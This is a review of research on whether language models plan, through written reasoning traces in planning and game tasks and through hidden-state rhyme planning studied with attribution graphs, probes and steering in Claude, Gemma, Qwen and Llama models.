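By writing down its steps, a model can spread a search that is too deep for one forward pass over many passes. The fine-tuned models in *The Depth Ceiling* reached a depth of 20 this way. Reasoning models write at length before answering hard questions, so much of their planning could take place in that text, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

### How text becomes working memory

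*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They can still solve a long problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them after each reset.

A language model works from the text so far, as a player in a board game works from the board. In practice, programs store the hidden states from earlier positions to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the text.

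Writing a token also gets around the limit on layers, because the next forward pass can use every layer again. A network that can trace two edges back from the goal in one pass can write down the node it reaches and continue from there. On a path of depth 20, it would find the first step after about ten passes.

The intermediate results seem to matter more than the sentences around them. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply large numbers step by step. When they deleted all the words from the training examples, leaving only numbers and symbols, the model did about as well.

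### Blocksworld as a path-star graph

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a reasoning model finds the shortest plan or just any plan that works. They treat a Blocksworld state as a path-star graph, with the table as the start node and each tower as an arm. Their small example has three towers, listed here from top to bottom:

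- b1, b7, b4, b2
- b6, b3
- b5, b8

The prompt lists facts such as "b7 is on b4" in random order, mixed with facts about the other towers, much as a path-star prompt shuffles its edges. To reach b4, the model has to work out that b7 is on b4 and that b1 is on b7 before it can identify the first move, which is to unstack b1.

In most of the test problems, the goal is a new tower made of blocks from different old towers. The shortest plan moves every block that covers a goal block to the table, which takes two actions each. It then stacks the goal blocks in order, again with two actions each, except for the bottom one, which stays where it is. If T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b, the length of the shortest plan is

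C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2 × (|T| − 1)

where the sum runs over the blocks in T. In one of the easier problems, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

One set of 43 problems had a single goal block in each tower, and the number of goal blocks rose from 4 to more than 200. The planner LAMA solved no problem with more than 24 goal blocks, and its plan for the problem with 24 had 284 actions when 188 would have been enough. Gemini 3 Pro found a shortest plan, with 766 actions, for a problem with 104 goal blocks.

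Gemini was still an unreliable planner. It produced valid plans for 14 of the 43 problems, and 9 of those plans were as short as possible. It solved no problem with more than 104 goal blocks, and one of its valid plans used 456 actions when 268 would have been enough. LAMA also had only 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

These problems also don't require comparing plans, because a solver that clears each goal block and then builds the new tower from the bottom up will get the shortest plan. General-purpose planners don't have this rule built in, so they search through an enormous number of possible sequences.

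Bohnet and colleagues then made this simple method inefficient. They put two goal blocks in each old tower and ordered the new tower so that the solver had to alternate between the old towers. The shortest plan now moves some blocks straight to the new tower instead of putting them on the table first. Gemini still produced valid plans for 18 of 50 problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Most of its other valid plans were about 25% to 35% too long. Gemini seems to have had a good procedure for the simpler problems rather than a general ability to find short plans.

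### Two explanations for the short plans

One explanation is that Gemini simulates the procedure step by step in its written reasoning. The other is that it has a geometric memory, like the models that memorised a huge path-star graph in the experiments by Noroozizadeh and colleagues. If blocks from the same tower have similar hidden states, the model could find the right tower without tracing every link.

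Only step-by-step simulation has direct support. In the problem with b3 and b16, a summary of Gemini's reasoning shows the model listing the seven blocks above b3 in the correct order, then the three above b16, and then checking the plan. Its reasoning also grew steadily with the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per action when it succeeded. Bohnet and colleagues could not examine Gemini's hidden states, so they have no comparable evidence for geometric memory. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found geometric memory only for graphs stored in a model's weights.

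Even the evidence for simulation is limited. Google releases summaries of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text. A model that drafted its plan a few times before answering would also write a fixed number of tokens per action, no matter how it found the plan.

### Search trees from a board game

A game is a better test of whether models compare alternatives, because the value of a move depends on how the opponent can reply. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Players can put a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers had access to the full reasoning of fourteen models, which gave them 9,696 traces from 1,092 games.

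GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. It listed every first move explicitly considered in the trace, then the replies considered for each of those moves, and so on, with instructions not to add moves that were not named in the trace. A person did the same for 140 traces. The two trees had the same maximum depth for 98.6% of these traces and were identical for 75%. Trees that differed typically did so by a single move.

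Models with larger search trees won more often. The benefit seemed to come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. Depth did not help predict a model's win rate beyond what breadth already predicted (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence by itself, because there were only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

The researchers also examined individual moves. They used a formula h to score any board by features such as two or three pieces in an open line, and asked which way of using the search tree best predicted the model's choice. A myopic player scores the board right after each candidate move and ignores everything later in the tree. A full-tree player starts from the last positions in the tree and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. The researchers also fitted a mixture of the two. The value of the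 board s after a candidate move is then

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min V(s′)

where s′ runs over the boards after each reply in the tree. With γ = 0 this is the myopic player, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree player.

The myopic version predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data, and the best value of γ was close to zero. On turns where only one version was right, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. With a more general set of board features, γ was zero for 10 models but reached 0.44 for one, so a few models may give later positions some weight.

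To find out whether the text affects the choice at all, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of finished traces from three models and had each model choose again immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision. The table shows how often the move changed, in percent:

| What else they deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
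| Everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Text about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the text clearly affects it. But keeping the paragraphs about first moves prevented most of the changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but fail to act on it.

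The deletions don't fully establish this, because the model had already written the whole trace. Suppose it considers several replies to a move and then writes a paragraph calling the move strong. Deleting the paragraphs about the replies leaves that judgment in place, even if the model reached it by considering those replies. The comparison of myopic and full-tree players doesn't have this problem, but it depends on how well h captures what makes a position good.

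The greatest depth in a trace averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, depending on the language model. Earlier research on the same game estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, and further as they gain experience. A full-tree model also predicted people's moves better than a myopic one. These depths are only roughly comparable, because researchers inferred people's search trees from their moves but read the language models' trees from text. A language model may also look ahead in its forward passes without writing it down.

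### How much is decodable before the model writes

If a model worked out its answer before it started writing, its written reasoning would be unnecessary. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Qwen3-32B and in a smaller model they had trained on the test tasks. At each point in the reasoning, they used probes to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

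One task was parity, which the model solved by going through a sequence and counting a certain digit. When Qwen3-32B had one digit left to process, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, which is no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.94. The whole sequence had been in the prompt from the beginning, so the model evidently had not worked out the answer in advance.

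The probes found little else about the upcoming text. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for later tokens. The total length of the reasoning was hard to predict except on tasks where it depended on the length of the question. On general knowledge questions, the probes could often detect a weak signal of the answer at the start, but they were usually less accurate than the model's own answers without written reasoning.

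These results suggest that written steps are necessary for tasks that require many dependent steps, but they don't show that the model starts without a plan. Someone starting to count a pile of coins has a plan for finding the total but doesn't know the total yet. To detect a plan like this, researchers would have to probe for the method instead of the answer.

Some written reasoning seems unnecessary. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes earlier studies in which researchers could rewrite or greatly shorten a model's reasoning with little effect on accuracy. Many of the reasoning tokens may explain an answer the model has already chosen.

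### The objection to reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating the tokens before an answer as a record of thinking. Training usually rewards a model only for its final answer, not for whether the earlier text is correct or describes how the model reached that answer. A model that writes "aha" may just be imitating how people write. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that these tokens improve performance, but suggest that they may do so by acting as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if the text makes no sense to a reader.

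Their main evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models to find paths through 30-by-30-square mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a search through it and a correct path. The logs came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. A program could therefore check every step of a log that a model wrote.

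The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each log described a search through the wrong maze, and trained another model on these examples. This table shows the results on new mazes of the same kind, in percent:

| Training examples | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Maze and path only | 10.0 | none written |
| With the correct log | 79.9 | 97.7 |
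| With a log from another maze | 83.3 | 0.0 |

The model trained on irrelevant logs did slightly better than the one trained on correct logs, and far better than the one without logs. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, raised the irrelevant-log model's accuracy to 99.5%, but the model still produced no valid logs. In a separate experiment with cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model trained on correct logs from 56% to 89%, but the share of valid logs among its correct answers fell from 81% to 43%.

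A large gain from written reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the planning happens in the text. The irrelevant logs may have helped by giving the network more forward passes for solving the maze. But training on swapped logs doesn't reward a model for using what it writes, because each log is unrelated to its maze. A model trained on correct logs might use them, and the swap doesn't test this.

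The maze experiments also cast doubt on trace length as a measure of planning. On mazes similar to those in training, harder problems led to longer traces, but on a different kind of maze the correlation disappeared. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) concludes that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Blocksworld appears very often in writing about AI, so Gemini's steady 47 tokens per action may partly reflect familiarity with the problem.

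The best reply to the objection comes from experiments in which researchers change the text and observe what the model does next. Zhu and colleagues interrupted their model while it was multiplying 8493 by 7 and changed a carried digit from 2 to 4. The model used the altered digit and wrote 59471 instead of 59451. When multiplying a number by 1, however, it sometimes ignored the altered digit and copied the number. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a navigation model, in which replacing the reasoning with a plausible but wrong version lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, to 16.8%.

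Written reasoning can therefore affect a model's answer without being a faithful account of how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates each number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 from the earlier ones. The program needs the earlier numbers, but they don't reveal what calculation it performs. It could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The numbers would look wrong to a reader but still lead the program to the right answer.

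### Whether stated outcomes decide the move

A model chooses by outcome in its written reasoning only if the consequences it writes for each option determine which option it takes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes Dyna-Think, which trains a model to choose this way by predicting the results of several possible actions in its reasoning and then taking the one with the best predicted result. Models that made better predictions also completed more tasks. This correlation doesn't show that the predictions determined the actions, because a more capable model would probably be better at both.

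Another task from Zhu and colleagues gives more direct evidence. The model has to find the largest sum along a path that moves only right or down through a grid of numbers. For each square, it writes the largest total of any path to that square, which is the square's own number plus the larger of the totals above and to the left. Suppose the total above is 12 and the total to the left is 9. If someone changes the 9 to 15, a model that uses these totals should add the square's number to 15 instead of 12.

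When the researchers replaced one total with a random number, the final answer often changed as the new number implied. This happened more reliably than in multiplication. The model was therefore using the written outcomes to choose between routes. However, the researchers had trained it to follow exactly this procedure, and it answered with a sum rather than a move.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models that play a game without such training. In four-in-a-row, even the myopic player compares outcomes, because it scores the board that each move would produce. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats on that board won more games. The models may therefore choose moves by comparing outcomes one move ahead, but a learned habit of blocking threats could produce the same moves.

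Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs but did not change the outcomes described in them, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. A more direct test would be to find a move that a model rejected because the opponent could win in reply, edit the text to make the reply harmless, and see whether the model now plays the move.

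## Evidence that Claude prepares a rhyme before writing the line

When a reasoning model plans in text, researchers can edit the plan and see whether the answer changes. A model that completes a couplet straight away writes no plan, so any preparation has to take place in its hidden states. It isn't obvious why a network would do this, since at the line break of the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku only has to predict "His", the first word of the new line, and "rabbit" comes six words later.

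### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons a hidden state might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something that only later predictions need. In the breadcrumbs explanation, it computes what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, a model reading a French text has to represent the language to predict the next word, and that representation also helps it predict a word fifty tokens later.

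Next-token training can reward pre-caching, even though each part of the loss concerns a single token. The prediction at position j uses hidden states from earlier positions, so reducing the loss at j can also change what the network computes at an earlier position i. The full gradient is

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position i. The terms with j > i reward preparation for later tokens.

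Wu and colleagues trained networks without those terms, a method they call myopic training. Such a network can still use its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to help predict later tokens. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary network, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary network's performance. The difference in loss between the two networks, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

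They began with an artificial task that should require pre-caching. The network reads a series of random numbers, and at each position it usually has to output the current number, xₙ. With probability p, it instead has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network can compute a sum of ten sines by calculating sin(10xₙ) at every position in layer 1, where the value has no immediate use, and adding the ten stored values in layer 2 when the sum is needed. Without this pre-caching, it would have to calculate all ten sines at once in its last layer.

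With p = 0.3, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary network after layer 1. With p = 0.01, a given sine has a 90% chance of never being used at a later position, but ordinary training still produced a network that computed the sines in advance.

The results on natural text were much less dramatic. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The researchers concluded that small language models rely mostly on breadcrumbs. When they repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion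 parameters, myopic training hurt the larger models more. The Pythia models had already had ordinary pretraining, so their gaps are not directly comparable with GPT-2's.

A small average gap is also weak evidence about whether a model plans rhymes. Very few tokens in web text are the last word of a couplet, so a model could pre-cache only for those words with hardly any effect on its average loss.

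### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. They expected the model to improvise, writing each line word by word and choosing a rhyming word only at the end. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

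1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. It differs from the transcoders described earlier in that each feature reads the hidden state at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record how much each position attends to each earlier one, and how far the transcoder's predictions are from the real MLP outputs.
3. Build a replacement model for this prompt. The features take the place of the MLPs, the attention stays fixed at its recorded values, and error terms make up for the transcoder's mistakes. On this prompt, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original.
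4. Calculate the direct influence of each feature s on each later feature t as aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the total weight of the direct paths between them. Because the attention is fixed, these influences simply add up.
5. Work back from the output word and discard whatever contributed little. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and errors in the graph, at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour it explains.
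6. Group features with similar meanings by hand.

The graph for "rabbit" traced the output back to features at the line break. Features at the end of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These candidate features then fed into features just before the end of the second line that promote the output "rabbit".

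Claude keeps the planned rhyme at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues often found important information at line breaks and punctuation marks, which every later position can attend to.

### Changing the planned word

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test that hypothesis, the researchers changed feature activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though this did not rhyme.

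The researchers then tried the intervention at each token, suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". It changed the final word only when applied at the line break. If the model picked its rhyme only on reaching the end of the line, the intervention should have worked best just before the final word. It had no effect there, which also suggests that the "green" feature does not simply make the model say "green" next.

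Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that an effect at a single position is not by itself evidence of planning. An intervention right before the final word could also work at only one position, by changing the output directly. The evidence for planning is that the effect occurs several words before the rhyme, and that the candidate words are already present there before Claude writes the line.

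The planned word also affected the middle of the line. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and these promoted "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the transition to one that suited "habit". This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. It spans more words than the choice of "an" before "accountant", because "like" comes three words before "rabbit".

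The researchers let the model rewrite the whole line after an intervention, sampling 500 lines per experiment, and it restructured the line to reach the new ending. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model originally ended the next line with "night", but after the "green" injection it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

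One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word, at least in some contexts.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder may have lacked features for some of the words, and their results are consistent with either explanation.

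### What the interventions prove and what they leave open

The experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a word before it starts a line, and that this representation influences both the ending and the words that lead up to it. The suppression experiments give the best evidence about the model's normal behaviour because they remove a representation it had produced by itself. The injection experiments show that the model can write towards a given word, but not how often it does so without an injection.

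If injecting "rabbit" only made the model write about rabbits, that would explain why the word appears in the line, but not why it comes at the end. In the small open-weight models Jacopin tested, an injected word that appeared at all nearly always came first in the line.

It is harder to say whether the early "rabbit" representation is pre-caching or breadcrumbs. If the ending helps the model choose words throughout the line, it may already help in choosing "His", so the representation would be useful immediately as well as later. A myopically trained version of Claude could help settle this. If it still represented its rhymes at the line break, breadcrumbs would be a sufficient explanation.

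The experiments also explain only part of how the candidates arise. The graph traces "rabbit" and "habit" to the sound of "grab it", but it holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why the model attended to the end of the first line when it reached the line break. The interventions don't show how the model came to favor "rabbit" over "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as "considering multiple alternatives". Their evidence is that both candidates were active and that the model ended the line with "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit". But both candidates can be active without the model comparing the lines they would lead to. One may be more strongly associated with the first line, much as a model gives different probabilities to many possible next tokens in every forward pass. To test whether the model compares the lines, researchers would have to change how well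 a line ending in "habit" would turn out and check whether the "habit" features became more or less active.

The method could also miss a comparison that took place. By default, an attribution graph includes only active features, so if the network had rejected a third rhyme by suppressing its features, that word would not appear in the graph.

### How far to trust the method

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely a replacement model matches the original when it runs without recorded attention or error terms. Their best replacement for a small 18-layer language model predicted the same next token 50% of the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original could easily predict. Error terms close this gap for a particular prompt, but they have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace where they come from.

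The two models may work differently inside even if their outputs are identical. To check, the researchers made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

Holding attention fixed can hide the most interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the answer came from a feature marking option B as correct, but not how the model had recognised the right year.

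These problems make the detailed route from "grab it" to "rabbit" less certain than the effect of the interventions. The researchers measured that effect in the real model, where the interventions changed the line's ending, so the result holds even if the graph that suggested the experiment is imperfect.

The more serious limits are on how far the result generalizes. Lindsey and colleagues ran the test at each token position on one poem. Their method worked well on about a quarter of prompts, and they say the cases they chose to publish from that quarter are a biased sample. Jacopin adds that they do not report how strongly they steered the features, and that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole experiment, because neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor its transcoder is public. Similar experiments on open-weight models have had mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in larger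 Qwen-3 models, while *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Newer Claude models

Anthropic has since studied rhymes in newer models without using attribution graphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in ordinary text and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

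When Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on the carrot couplet, this method's description of the hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The description also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt, so the details of these descriptions are not reliable.

To test whether the word "rabbit" in the description affected how the line ended, the researchers edited the description. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", converted both versions back into hidden states, and used the difference to steer the model at the line break. When the added vector was at least half as long as the hidden state, the lines no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

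The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also replaced the carrot with cheese, so it may have changed the topic as well as the planned ending. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues completely replaced the hidden state instead of adding to it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme, although Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently switched to "mouse". They suggest that the newer model's plan may have most of its effect at a different layer, or may be spread over several tokens.

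Opus 4.6 may also have recalled the ending of the carrot couplet instead of composing a line towards it. Anthropic had published the couplet in March 2025, so it could have been in the model's training data, and Opus 4.6 completed it with exactly the same line as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a different couplet and method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the method measures how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's tendency to output that token, immediately or later. Averaging the results over a thousand prompts gives a direction in the hidden states for that token.

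Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light". Since "light" also rhymes with "night", this is a more natural change of plan than switching to "green". But the researchers made this replacement at every token, including the one just before "coming", so the experiment shows that a representation of the ending affects an earlier word, but not that the model's choice at the start of the line caused the change.

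Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a broader test in which researchers removed the most active of these directions throughout the text, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The model still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its rhyming poetry became worse than that of a much smaller model. This is consistent with good rhymes depending on words the model represents in advance. However, the removal also hurt summaries and almost eliminated multi-step reasoning, so the poems may have suffered for reasons other than the loss of a planned rhyme.

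## Disagreement over rhyme planning in open-weight models

Outside researchers cannot repeat Anthropic's rhyme experiments on Claude, but three studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models. *What's the plan?* concludes that implicit planning, or planning in a model's hidden states, is a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that Qwen-3 models choose the earlier words of a line to lead to its rhyme. Ma and Rui tested fourteen models and found that only one relied on rhyme information at the line break.

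These studies tested many of the same models, and similar experiments produced similar results. They disagree mainly about which results count as evidence of a plan.

### Steering a rhyme at one token

*What's the plan?* covers 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used Claude to write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". For each pair of rhyme families, they used 85 lines from each to compute a steering vector that points from the first family towards the second.

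Each model then completed other first lines from the first family while the researchers added the vector at one token, either the line's last word or the line break. They used whichever layer and position worked best.

Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B usually ended the second line with "every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "pain", the preferred ending became "sun and rain". In nearly every model, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Steering succeeded much less often than that only in the models that were worst at rhyming.

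The researchers also tested whether the rhyme had shaped the words before it. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model has nothing to rhyme with. If it still tends to choose a word that rhymes with "brick", the remaining words must make such a word more likely.

All 23 models passed this regeneration test, restoring the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, models returned to the new rhyme family at a similar rate.

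Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break, where Claude represents its planned rhyme, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

### How Qwen-3 finds its rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, and about 80% if only the vowels had to match, as in "craze" and "page".

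They then used transcoders to trace how the models had produced up to 100 of their successful rhymes. In the larger models, the process usually went like this:

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning its ending.
2. Near the end of the line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound to match.
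4. Similar sound features become active in the second line and promote a rhyming word.

Interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the step 2 features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some outputs contained several rhymes in a row, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". Reversing the same features left the lines fluent but reduced the larger models' rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed every time.

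A model might attend to the end of the first line either to improvise a rhyme or to retrieve a stored plan. Which explanation is more likely depends on the information at that position. In Qwen-3 it is mostly sounds, such as a vowel or a final consonant, whereas Claude had features for particular words.

To test for backward planning, the researchers steered the models by replacing the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The researchers then removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines and had the model complete each one while again steering the model towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with either line, so the steered line had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

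Steering did change the middle of the line, though. In the two larger models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than lines produced by ordinary random sampling. The sound features evidently influenced earlier words, but the test did not detect that those words set up the new rhyme.

A few couplets showed preparation over a short distance. For example, before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "in the night", a feature that promoted "night" was already active. Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features of this kind while models continued fragments of children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered texts contained the intended word, made sense and adapted the wording to fit it.

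### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui asked whether a probe applied at the line break can detect the upcoming rhyme, and then whether the model uses that information. They tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion.

On ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing common tokens. In couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes did on ordinary text. They also did better than probes at the first token of the new line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the other two model families, it was clear in each family's largest model but not in the small ones.

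For the patching experiment, the researchers wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on one line of a pair and replaced its hidden state at one token with the state from the other line. The table shows how often the new line rhymed with the other line's last word when they replaced the state at every layer, in percent:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
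|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the state at the best single layer redirected 63% of the lines (confidence interval 48% to 78%). Replacing the state at the last word stops working around layer 30, and replacing it at the line break starts working at about the same layer.

Five pairs is a very small sample, but Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with steering vectors and many more lines. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. *What's the plan?* also found a strong effect in that model. Its other positive case, Gemma 2 9B, was not among the fourteen models in the patching study, so the two sets of results are compatible.

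The information reaches the line break through a few attention heads, the units within a layer that each attend to earlier tokens in their own way. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three had almost none, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of the lines.

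In a stricter version of this experiment, the researchers passed on only the information those five heads had picked up from the last word. This redirected 57% of the lines, or about 90% of the full effect, although the 90% figure is imprecise because there were so few pairs. Random sets of heads had no effect.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes could read the rhyme at the line break, but changing the state there had almost no effect. These models probably make little use of the rhyme information that attention copies there.

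Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the probes reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. The researchers then replaced that hidden state at every layer with the one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. All the models tested switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually kept the original.

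A model might also store the relevant information at earlier tokens, where this replacement would not affect it. But the sentences showed little sign of planning. One described "a small, curious fox", using adjectives that would suit many other animals. The probes may have detected something about the story that merely made a fox likely.

### A plan or a remembered cue

Suppose the first line ends in "brick", and researchers change the hidden state at that word to resemble the state at "pain". The model then ends the second line with "rain". The change may have replaced a plan to end with a word like "trick". Or the model may have had no plan, and the change altered its record of how the first line ended, which it used only later, when choosing a rhyme.

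Success at steering the last word of a line cannot show that a model planned its rhyme. A model that used the previous line's rhyme word only when choosing the last word would also produce the wrong rhyme if that earlier word were changed.

Several details suggest that these interventions mostly changed the stored cue. Steering at the last word worked best in the lower layers, where the hidden state still mainly reflects the word itself. Four of the five successful patches that Ma and Rui give as examples are in the first three layers. In one, they replaced the state at "bliss" with the state at "joy", and the new line ended in "toy". Replacing the state that early is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt. The sound features that Hanna and Ameisen found at the end of the first line also look more like a cue than a chosen ending.

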